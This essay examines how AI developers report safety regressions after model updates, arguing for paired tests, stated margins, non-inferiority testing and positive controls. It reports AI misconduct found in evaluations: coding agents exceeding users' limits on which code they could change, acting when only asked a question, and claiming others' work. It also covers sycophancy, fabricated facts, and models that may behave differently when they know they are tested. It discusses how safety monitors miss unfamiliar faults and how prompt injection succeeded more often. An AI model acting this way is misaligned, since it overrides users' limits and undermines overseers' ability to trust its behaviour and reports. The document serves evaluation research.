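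Readers can allow for the effect of evaluation awareness only if developers publish its size and direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little indication of how that awareness had changed the model's behaviour. AISI gave a similar caution about one of its own null results. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

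## What developers have reported after updates

Developers publish most of their safety comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. To judge a card's claim of "no change", a reader needs to know the number of prompts, a confidence interval for the difference, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) and whether the test was paired. Recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic give some of these for some tests. Where they are missing, a reader can sometimes work out limits from the published scores.

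### Nine categories "on par"

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two on challenging conversations in nine categories of harmful content. OpenAI reports the share of responses that did not break its policies, and subtracting those shares from 100% gives these unsafe rates:

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
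|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 7.5% | +7.5 points |
| Hate | 5.7% | 13.2% | +7.5 points |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.1% | +2.8 points |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 5.9% | +2.5 points |
| Other sexual content | 6.7% | 7.5% | +0.8 points |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.0% | 0.7% | +0.7 points |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 2.9% | 2.1% | −0.8 points |
| Violence | 16.9% | 15.4% | −1.5 points |
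| Harassment | 21.0% | 17.8% | −3.2 points |
| Unweighted average | 6.4% | 8.2% | +1.8 points |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 performs "on par" with its predecessor and says that "[f]or most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." It doesn't report the number of prompts, an uncertainty interval or the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for this comparison, or say whether the test was paired. "Most" suggests that at least one regression was significant, but OpenAI doesn't identify any.

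The unsafe rate rose in six categories and fell in three. If the direction of each change were decided by a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time (sign test, p = 0.51), so the direction of the changes is weak evidence of a general regression. But the sign test doesn't account for the size of the changes. The two largest rises are each more than twice the largest fall, and the average unsafe rate rose by more than a quarter.

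The evidence looks stronger with eight more scores included. These come from OpenAI's tests of requests that combine text and images, simulated conversations about mental health, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. All eight got worse. Of the 17 scores so far, 14 worsened and three improved, which gives a p-value of 0.013. But the card has six more scores on how the model acts as an agent, such as whether it avoids destroying a user's files. Three of these improved, one worsened and two stayed the same. Including them raises the p-value to 0.08. A reader who picks the tables after seeing the scores can therefore make the decline look statistically significant or not. The scores also aren't independent, since self-harm appears in three of the tables.

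The share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI reported both scores without commenting on the difference.

### Working out the size of a test from its verdict

GPT-5.4 had no failures on extremism. If OpenAI ran each prompt once on each version, no prompt could flip from fail to pass, and every GPT-5.5 failure was a flip from pass to fail. A two-sided exact test requires at least six flips in the same direction for significance, so a non-significant result means that GPT-5.5 failed on at most five prompts.

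The published score of 92.5% could mean three failures in 40 prompts, four in 53 or five in 67. Fisher's exact test, a standard unpaired test for small counts, gives the same limit. With five failures in 67, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's unsafe rate on such prompts runs from about 2% to 17%. If OpenAI used 80 prompts or more, the regression was statistically significant and extremism is one of the categories OpenAI didn't name.

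Similar limits follow for the other categories. The flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two unsafe rates, a limit it reaches only when the versions share no failures. Putting that maximum into McNemar's test gives the largest number of prompts for which a rise would still fall short of significance:

n = 3.84 × (old unsafe rate + new unsafe rate)/rise².

A second limit requires no assumption about flips. A non-significant rise is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors above it, so the upper end is more than twice the observed rise.

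| Category | Observed rise | Most prompts, if not significant | Interval then reaches at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 7.5 points | 67 | 15 points |
| Hate | 7.5 points | about 130 | 15 points |
| Self-harm | 2.8 points | about 280 | 5.6 points |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.5 points | about 620 | 5.0 points |
| Other sexual content | 0.8 points | about 11,000 | 1.6 points |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.7 points | about 770 | 1.4 points |

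(These limits allow for rounding in the published scores. Where the old version had some failures, the exact test would allow up to a third more prompts.)

For self-harm, the old unsafe rate was 1.3%. If the rise was not significant, the test could not exclude a rise of 5.6 points, which would make the new rate about five times the old one. The minimum detectable effect would have been at least 4 points, because it equals 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.43 times the 1.96 needed for significance. A nonsignificant result would therefore be weak evidence that the two models are equally safe on self-harm.

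If the tests had been larger, with 500 prompts in every category, the rises in extremism, hate and self-harm would all have been statistically significant. OpenAI's statement about "most" categories could still be true, because it would hold for the other six.

The card also reports perfect extremism scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which a comparison of only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 leaves out. If all four models had run on the same prompts and were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from any of them. The chance of all the failures coming from GPT-5.5 would then be 1 in 64 with three failures, 1 in 256 with four and 1 in 1,024 with five. Extremism stands out partly because it is one of the worst of nine results, and multiplying by nine to correct for that gives p-values of 0.14, 0.035 and 0.009. So even a test too small to separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4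 could have provided fair evidence that GPT-5.5 was worse than the three earlier models.

### Explaining a bad score after the fact

OpenAI investigated the hate score and attributed it to requests to translate text that contained disallowed material. Such translations don't violate its policies, so the judge had labelled acceptable responses unsafe. This explanation is plausible. Excluding the hate score lowers the average rise from 1.8 points to 1.1.

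OpenAI left the original score in the table with a footnote and did not give a corrected one. The judge presumably graded GPT-5.4's responses to the same translation requests, so some of that model's 5.7% may also be mistaken. Relabelling the translations for both versions would show whether a smaller regression remained.

A developer who reviews only the scores that got worse removes false regressions but leaves false improvements in place. If the judge had missed some of GPT-5.5's harassment, for instance, the 3.2-point improvement in that category would have stood, and the corrected table would have made the model look safer than it was. Reviewing flips in both directions in every category avoids this bias.

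When OpenAI looked for deceptive behaviour on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that its method of removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms, which may affect the two models differently. The increase remains unexplained, and OpenAI planned to investigate further.

### Estimates from real conversations

The nine-category test consists of difficult cases, so its unsafe rates are a poor measure of how often users receive unsafe responses. To estimate that, OpenAI took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 use, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labelled the new responses automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would be flagged for harassment before any other safeguard acted on them. The unsafe rate on the difficult harassment prompts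 was 17.8%, more than 300 times as high.

This design has two strengths. The mix of conversations comes from actual use, so a rate of 0.056% translates directly into 560 responses per million. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 write its own final responses again and compared them with the originals, which works like a rerun control. OpenAI acknowledges that this comparison revealed differences caused by the method itself, some of them large. Even so, its earlier research found that the method could predict whether a new model would bring very significant increases.

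Small increases are harder to detect. To detect a doubling of a 0.056% rate with 80% power, OpenAI would need about 14,000 conversations, even if every flip went the same way. The method also replaces only the last response, so if GPT-5.5 tends to lead long conversations somewhere harmful, the test will miss it because GPT-5.4 wrote the earlier turns. The simulated mental health conversations test for this better because each one develops in response to what the tested model writes.

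### Breaking up an aggregate

OpenAI's analysis of coding agents is the most informative comparison in the card. OpenAI took partly completed tasks from its staff's use of its models to write software, and had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue each one, which makes the comparison paired. A simulator stood in for outside systems so that neither model could do real damage. When another model tried to tell simulated continuations from the originals, it picked the original 52.5% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. A monitoring model then graded the final step of each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4.

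GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, and nearly all of the difference was in low-severity behaviour. Level 3 behaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and level 4 behaviour never occurred.

OpenAI also grouped the flagged cases by what the user had been doing and what the model did wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the cases. Some groups had statistically significant increases. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored a user's limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Developers can train against these specific faults and customers can watch for them, which they could not easily do if told only that the model was "slightly more misaligned".

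The tests of individual groups were exploratory, so their significant results deserve some caution. OpenAI defined the groups partly by the model's own actions and drew them from cases that the monitor had already flagged. A few significant increases are also less surprising the more groups OpenAI tested. New tasks designed to provoke each fault would show whether the increases are real.

The equal rates of severe behaviour are weaker evidence than they look. At a rate of 0.01%, detecting a doubling takes about 79,000 paired cases in the easiest circumstances. The evidence also depends on the monitor's accuracy, which OpenAI measured. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated as level 3, the monitor gave the same rating 97.6% of the time over ten runs each. That figure is less certain than it appears because the 210 runs cover only 21 different transcripts. On 63 borderline transcripts,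 the monitor gave a level 3 rating only 69% of the time.

The card also reports how well a monitor could infer a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Averaged over all the tests, GPT-5.5 was comparable to earlier models, but it did worse on two tests that used health questions. OpenAI read the individual cases and concluded that both declines were real. In one of the tests, GPT-5.5 adopted a patient's own diagnosis more often, while its reasoning showed no sign of relying on it.

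### Which version to compare with

Whether an update looks like a regression can depend on which earlier version the developer compares it with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of its predecessor. The new model did better than the August 2025 version on every harmful-content test, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (encouraging an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT).

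Both comparisons are correct, because the October version was better than the August one on those four tests. But people using ChatGPT in early November 2025 already had the October version, so for them the update was a regression on those tests. A report that compared the update only with the August version would have shown only improvements.

GPT-5.5's results on self-harm show the same effect over four models. The unsafe rates for the three self-harm tests were as follows (the first three models are the Thinking versions):

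| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging conversations | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Text with images | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Simulated conversations | 9.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, with rates about three to thirteen times as high. It was nearly level with GPT-5.2 on two tests and worse on one, and it did better than GPT-5.1 on all three.

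GPT-5.5 may look worse on self-harm because GPT-5.4's scores were unusually high by chance. A model that follows such scores will tend to look worse even if the two are equally safe. Chance is a less convincing explanation for drops in three separate tests, though the tests may share a judge and similar prompts. Alternatively, GPT-5.4 may really have been better at handling self-harm, and GPT-5.5 lost the gain. OpenAI describes the small regressions on images as not significant and doesn't comment on the simulated conversations. A reader who looks at each table separately would miss that self-harm results got worse in all of them. A new self-harm test, with prompts that neither model had seen, could distinguish between the two explanations.

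Averaged over all nine harmful-content categories, GPT-5.5's unsafe rate is 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.4's and 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but 2.5 points lower than GPT-5.1's. Whether the average shows a regression therefore depends on which earlier model is the baseline.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, its automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 is the natural baseline for someone upgrading within the same line, but a customer moving from Opus 5 should expect a small regression. The overall score also combines changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or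 falsely claim to have finished a task.

Developers can also lose a baseline when they retire a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) no longer includes the prompt-injection test on which GPT-5.5's score had fallen to 96.3%, because recent models have saturated it. Replacing a test that every model passes is sensible because it can't show improvement, but a developer who keeps running a small part of it would notice if the failures returned.

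### Results from live use

OpenAI was also unusually open about uncertainty in its GPT-5.1 addendum. Alongside its prepared tests, it reported early results from A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. It warned that these results had wide error bars because undesired responses in sensitive conversations are extremely rare and the A/B tests were fairly small. It labelled most of the results as having low statistical confidence but still stated the direction of each.

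That made it possible to compare them with the prepared tests:

| Subject and model | Prepared test | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

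(The baselines are the October version for Instant and GPT-5 Thinking for Thinking.)

For GPT-5.1 Instant, both methods indicated a regression on emotional reliance. If OpenAI had reported the A/B result as "no significant change", readers would not have known that it agreed with the other test. Two weak results in the same direction are somewhat stronger evidence than either alone. For example, two independent tests with one-sided p-values of 0.10 combine to about 0.056 by Fisher's method. That is still inconclusive, so it was appropriate for OpenAI to keep investigating after the release.

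For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the prepared conversations and the A/B test gave conflicting results on the same subject, but both could be right. The prepared conversations are typically very long and already contain bad responses from earlier models, so they measure how a model behaves when a conversation has gone wrong. The A/B test measures how it behaves in ordinary conversations. An update can improve that ordinary behavior while making the model slightly worse in conversations that have already gone wrong.

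### Reports with intervals

OpenAI published 95% confidence intervals for one group of tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. The tests used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the intervals show how precisely they measured each model's refusal rate.

However, an interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts and doesn't correct for how they were chosen. OpenAI's automated attackers had written these prompts to break earlier GPT models, which, as the company explains, lowers those models' scores. Astra would look better on such a set even if it were no safer in general. OpenAI partly addressed a related concern by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra. Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers, which can change their approach during a conversation.

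Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gave conclusions without confidence intervals. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on requests that combine text and images, and OpenAI writes that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Because the regression wasn't significant, the data must also be compatible with one at least twice as large as the one measured. OpenAI's summary of its production benchmarks is that Astra performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor, but a reader can't tell how large a regression would still count as "on par".

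OpenAI qualified the card's conclusions more carefully than it reported intervals. Six days after the release, it amended the alignment section to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also gave the size of one important test, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of flags. If they were as rare as the level 3 behaviour in the GPT-5.5 analysis, 54,000 tasks would produce about five flags for one model and three for the other, too few to show a difference. Counts of 500 and 250 would be very strong evidence of one.

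An older Anthropic report included uncertainty figures that let readers check whether a change was significant. It gave Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on harmful requests, compared with 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Claude Opus 4. The ± figures could be standard errors or 95% margins, but the improvement of 1.49 points is significant in either case. Even on an unpaired test, the difference is 2.9 standard errors from zero if they are standard errors and 5.6 if they are 95% margins.

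Applying the formula for the standard error of a rate to the same figures gives a test size of about 1,450 responses per model on the first reading and about 5,500 on the second. Anthropic tested each model with and without extended thinking, and the overall margin exactly matches a calculation that treats those two runs as independent. If the runs used the same requests, the true margin is wider. In the worst case, where errors in the two runs always coincide, the improvement would still be about 2.0 standard errors from zero on the less favourable reading.

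### "Within the margin of error"

Developers sometimes dismiss a small decline because the new score lies within the old one's margin of error. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, but within the margin of error. It says much the same about a factual accuracy score for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's score on a test of gender stereotypes with more than 600 prompts was within GPT-5.4's confidence interval.

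This check can miss a regression when both versions answered the same prompts. In the 1,000-prompt example, the old unsafe rate was 4.0%, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 5.2%, and the new rate of 5.2% lies just inside it. Yet McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.007 for the 20-flip result, which has the same two rates. To tell whether the rate changed, developers need an interval for the difference, calculated from the paired results. Their claims may well be right, but being "within the margin of error" isn't enough to establish them.

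Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 is better in another respect because it specifies what changed. The company calls the model's overall safety performance "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5, but reports that responses to single harmful requests were slightly worse, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A police force or a human rights group, which might care much more about surveillance than about the average, can find that result in the summary.

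The same report shows a trade-off between helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Of the models compared as coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. A single score for correct handling could have hidden the low refusal rate, because the high rate of legitimate help would have offset it. These tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website improved the handling of harmful requests. A regression in the underlying model may therefore affect developers who write their own instructions more than people who use the website.

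OpenAI and Anthropic did not report an MDE or a count of flips in each direction for any of the comparisons described here. For one test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI did decide in advance that a 30% jump in biochemistry knowledge between models would call for further investigation, and it then measured a rise of 1.35%. It did not report how large a regression it would have accepted in the nine categories of harmful content.

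### The GPT-4o update

The best-known safety regression after an update is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI reported that the update had looked good in A/B tests and its other evaluations, but that no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so the case did not involve a borderline p-value.

In a paired comparison, the update would have shown many changed responses but no worsening flips, because no judge was instructed to count flattery as a fault. The evaluations therefore had no minimum detectable effect (MDE) for sycophancy. No increase in sycophancy, however large, could have produced a significant result, even with more prompts.

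More participants would not have fixed the A/B tests either. People often like being agreed with, so flattery can improve the results of an A/B test that relies on users' reactions. With more users, the favourable result would only have become more statistically significant.

By November 2025, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release checks, and these additions found the slight regressions in GPT-5.1 Instant. Neither problem is the same as sycophancy, but they can overlap with it, as when a model validates a delusion or encourages dependence.

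A developer can't write a test for every fault, but it can estimate how well its monitoring would catch a fault that nobody had listed. To do this for GPT-5.5's coding monitor, OpenAI took examples of known kinds of misbehaviour, removed the description of each kind from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated about 95% of the level 3 cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. At the time, OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed more than half of the serious cases of an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI was developing further checks to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

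## Testing whether a new version is no worse

When OpenAI called GPT-5.5 "on par" with GPT-5.4, it did not specify how much worse a model could be and still count as on par. In a non-inferiority test, the developer must set the largest worsening they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, before anyone runs the evaluation. They then have to show that any true worsening from the update is smaller than that margin.

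### Reversing the burden of proof

McNemar's test starts from the assumption that the update changed nothing, and a developer who collects little data will usually end up keeping that assumption. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. If δ is the margin, the hypotheses are

null: the true rise in the unsafe rate is δ or more;

alternative: the true rise is less than δ.

A small or noisy evaluation now leaves the developer assuming that the update is unacceptably worse. To reject that assumption, they need an upper confidence bound below δ. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses this rule. It is the US drug regulator's guidance for trials that compare a new drug with an existing one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

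Altman and Bland give a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever claims safety. They write that it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is evidence for it, but that in public health a lack of evidence of harm may not justify inaction. They also cite a review of 71 trials with clearly non-significant results, which found that only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

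The FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work and explicitly excludes their safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does include "non-inferior safety", which means showing that a treatment does not increase the risk of a side effect by an unacceptably large amount. An AI developer needs to show something very similar after an update.

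AI developers rarely set a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that described a compressed model's losses as negligible or nearly so, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

### Applying a 1-point margin

In the 48-flip result, the unsafe rate rose by 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.69. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.2 + 1.64 × 0.69, or about 2.3 points, so the update does not meet a 1-point margin. The 20-flip result doesn't meet it either, with an upper bound of 1.9 points. Both drug regulators use a stricter bound, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval, which is 2.6 points for the 48-flip result and 2.1 for the 20-flip result.

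With 48 flips in 1,000 prompts, the new version would fail even if 24 labels had worsened and 24 had improved, because the upper bound would still be 1.1 points. To pass, it would need at most 23 worsening flips and at least 25 improving ones.

The number of prompts needed depends on the distance between the margin and the true change:

n = (z for the significance level + z for power)² × flip rate/(δ − true rise)².

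For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the squared multiplier is about 6.2. At a flip rate of 4.8%, a developer whose update leaves the average unchanged needs about 3,000 prompts to show that it meets a 1-point margin. With the same number of prompts, a one-sided McNemar's test has 80% power to detect a 1-point rise, so its minimum detectable effect (MDE) is also 1 point. If the new version is actually 0.5 points worse, the developer needs about 12,000 prompts to show that it meets the margin. If it is 0.5 points better, about 1,300 are enough.

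The formula relies on a normal approximation, which becomes inaccurate when flips are rare. By the rule of three, a developer who saw no flips would need at least 300 independent prompts to meet a 1-point margin.

### Four possible outcomes

A confidence interval shows whether the unsafe rate rose and whether any rise is smaller than the margin. The four possible combinations, for a 1-point margin and two-sided 95% intervals, are as follows:

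| Outcome | Worsening and improving flips | Prompts | Net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 30 and 18 | 1,000 | +1.2 points | −0.2 to 2.6 |
| Worse | 16 and 4 | 1,000 | +1.2 points | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| No worse | 245 and 235 | 10,000 | +0.1 points | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Both | 265 and 215 | 10,000 | +0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A significance test alone would label both the first and third results "no significant change", although only the third rules out a rise of 1 point. The second result shows a regression, but we can't tell whether it is tolerable because the interval includes values on both sides of the margin.

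A new version can be significantly worse than the old one and still pass a non-inferiority test if the regression is smaller than the margin. The FDA gives the example of a drug that is inferior to the existing one but still meets the standard for non-inferiority. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, is an example from AI. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the two languages for four models, but no difference was larger than 4.8 points and the margin was 10. The paper calls the results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That may be fair for puzzles, but if a model's starting unsafe rate were 4%, a 10-point margin would allow the rate to more than triple.

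### Equivalence and the two one-sided tests

An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test because it must show that the two versions differ by less than the margin in either direction. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) explains the usual method. It comes from research on generic drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that its product delivers about as much of the drug to the blood as the original. The developer runs one test to reject a change of +δ or more and another to reject a change of −δ or less, and can claim equivalence only if both succeed at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −δ and +δ. (The EMA's draft requires this of the 95% interval.) With a 1-point margin, a 4.8% flip rate and no true change, 80% power requires about 4,100 prompts, compared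 with 3,000 for non-inferiority.

A model can fail an equivalence test because it became safer. Chimeraforge's *Batch Inference Safety Under Non-Determinism* (*Technical Report 138 v2*, 2026) used equivalence tests with a 3-point margin to compare prompts run alone with prompts batched alongside jailbreaks. It reports that every model passed. But Llama 3.2 3B's safety score was 1.4 points higher in the jailbreak batches, and the published p-value of 0.18 implies a 90% interval that reaches about 3.1 points. By that calculation, the model narrowly fails the equivalence test only because its score may have risen by more than 3 points, and it easily passes a non-inferiority test.

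Non-inferiority is therefore the better standard for most updates. Equivalence makes more sense for a change that should not affect behaviour, such as new serving software. In that case, an unexpected improvement could mean that the model has started refusing harmless requests or that the judge is scoring its responses incorrectly.

Schuirmann mainly criticized the then-common practice of declaring two drugs equivalent if a test found no significant difference and had at least 80% power to detect one as large as the limit. A developer who reports a null result together with an MDE could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the margin is 2 points. The 48-flip result is not significant and its MDE is 1.9 points, so the update wrongly passes under this rule, even though the one-sided upper bound is 2.3 points. If the developer runs ten times as many prompts and finds the same proportions, the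 1.2-point rise becomes highly significant. With more data, the update wrongly fails under the same rule, even though the upper bound has fallen to 1.6 points, which is within the margin.

Schuirmann demonstrated the same flaw with equivalence limits of ±20 units. Under the shortcut, an observed difference of 10 passed as equivalent when the standard error was 6 but failed when it was 2. In large studies, the shortcut's chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could approach 20%, while two one-sided tests keep that chance at 5%.

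### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine how much worsening is acceptable. Schuirmann left the choice of limits to experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not … the statistician!" For a safety evaluation, the people who set this margin need to know what an additional unsafe response would do to users and others.

Drug regulators often base the margin on the benefit of the existing treatment. Past trials showed that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, cut deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. When a manufacturer tested a newer drug, reteplase, against it, the FDA wanted the trial to rule out losing more than half of that lower limit, or 1.05 points. Reteplase met this margin. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies the same rule to AI models that generate images, setting the margin at half of the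 comparison method's effect.

This rule would be far too lenient for safety. If safety training had lowered a model's unsafe rate from 60% to 4%, half of the benefit would be 28 points. The EMA makes the same objection for drugs, noting that an existing treatment's large effect does not make it acceptable to lose a large part of that effect.

The image study also sets a minimum margin of twice the standard error of its baseline. This prevents an impossibly strict test, but it also gives a noisier evaluation a wider margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives 2 points as the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show. That figure is useful for planning, but a developer who needs a 0.4-point margin can't use 2 points just because the test is too small. According to the EMA, if no feasible trial can meet the right margin, researchers should acknowledge this rather than pick an arbitrary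 margin they can meet.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) has a better source for its margin. It tested whether AI agents benefit from sharing their internal caches, and used a margin of 2.8 points because that was the gain claimed for the method. An effect smaller than that could not account for the claimed gain.

Two release checks show what can go wrong when the margin isn't chosen carefully. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that proposes new instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rejects any that raise the measured unsafe rate on about 90 prompts, so its margin is zero. It once rejected an instruction because a platform error had removed one response, which made one failure in 89 look worse than one in 90. Another instruction passed with no failures, but its true unsafe rate could still have been as high as 3.3%. The check in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*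 (2026) is too lenient. It requires a task success rate of 80%, although earlier builds had achieved 92% to 95%, so a new build could lose 12 points or more and still pass.

A margin can be absolute, such as 1 percentage point, or relative, such as a quarter of the old unsafe rate. These two margins are equal when the old rate is 4% but differ at other rates. If the old rate is 0.1%, the absolute margin allows it to rise to 1.1%, eleven times as high. The relative margin allows a rise of 0.025 points. Ruling out a larger rise would take about 200,000 prompts, even if only 0.2% of labels flipped. If the old rate is 20%, the same relative margin allows a rise of 5 points.

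Neither kind of margin takes account of how serious the harm is, so a developer needs a separate margin for each category. The following figures are only illustrative, and the last column assumes no true change and 80% power:

| Category | Old unsafe rate | Margin | Flip rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insults | 15% | 2 points | 10% | about 1,500 |
| Self-harm | 2% | 0.5 points | 2% | about 4,900 |
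| Help with weapons | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0.2% | about 49,000 |

If the developer used the 2-point margin for every category, the unsafe rate for weapons could rise from 0.1% to almost 2.1% and the new version would still pass. A single margin on the average is no safer. If a fifth of the prompts are about self-harm and the margin on the average is 1 point, the unsafe rate for self-harm could rise by almost 5 points with no change in the other categories.

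Requiring every category to pass does not increase the risk of wrongly concluding that the update is no worse, because failing any one category blocks that conclusion. It does make harmless updates fail more often. With ten independent categories and 80% power in each, an update that changes nothing has only an 11% chance of passing all ten tests. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2.2 times as many prompts per category.

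Developers may want a wider margin when the new version is more capable or helpful. The EMA advises against widening a margin at the planning stage to allow for benefits not yet shown in a trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, gives the example of dissolving scaffolds for coronary arteries. Their expected advantages were supposed to justify some loss of effectiveness, but turned out to be absent or even disadvantages.

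### Showing that the evaluation could have failed

Two versions can look equally safe because they are equally safe or because the evaluation can't tell them apart. Medical researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". US regulations, as quoted in the FDA's guidance, require reports of trials meant to show that two drugs are similar to assess it, because similarity "can mean either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". OpenAI's evaluations of the GPT-4o update lacked assay sensitivity for sycophancy, so the update could have passed a non-inferiority test however small the margin.

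Finding a difference shows that a trial was sensitive enough to detect one. *Through the looking glass* points out that a non-inferiority trial has no such internal check. Careless work therefore makes it easier to claim non-inferiority. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The batching study with few confirmed batches had a similar problem, since many of its "batched" prompts may have run alone.

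An imperfect judge has the same effect. If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a true rise of 1 point appears as 0.78 points. If the margin is 1 point and the developer ignores the judge's errors, an update that is exactly 1 point worse will pass about 11% of evaluations with 3,000 prompts, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 prompts, it will pass about 19%. The developer can prevent this by applying the same correction to the margin, which lowers it to 0.78 points.

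In medicine, the best check that a trial can detect a difference is to use three groups, including one on placebo. This is often unethical, because the placebo group goes without a treatment known to work. An AI developer can run the equivalent without endangering anyone by including a positive control, which is a model deliberately weakened with a known fault that the evaluation should find.

The simplest positive control tests only the judge and the statistics. The developer reruns the old version on 3,000 prompts, replaces 30 randomly chosen safe responses with unsafe ones and gives the whole set to the judge. This adds a 1-point regression. If 3% of labels flip on an ordinary rerun, a one-sided McNemar's test should detect the added regression about 86% of the time. A much lower detection rate over many trials would mean the judge is missing the unsafe responses.

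To test the prompts as well, the developer has to train a copy of the model to have the fault and run it through the whole evaluation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends this kind of check for systems that monitor AI models. It notes that Anthropic trains intentionally misaligned models, including overt saboteurs and deceptive ones, to test whether its monitoring detects them.

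The fault should be about as large as the margin. In Chimeraforge's study, storing weights at about 2 bits instead of 8 worked as an accidental positive control, lowering the safety scores of three models by 15 to 60 points on 55 prompts. The evaluation could evidently detect a collapse, but that is little evidence that it could detect a 1-point rise. The fault also has to be in the behavior the evaluation is meant to measure. For example, a model that readily explains how to build weapons can't be used to test whether an evaluation detects sycophancy.

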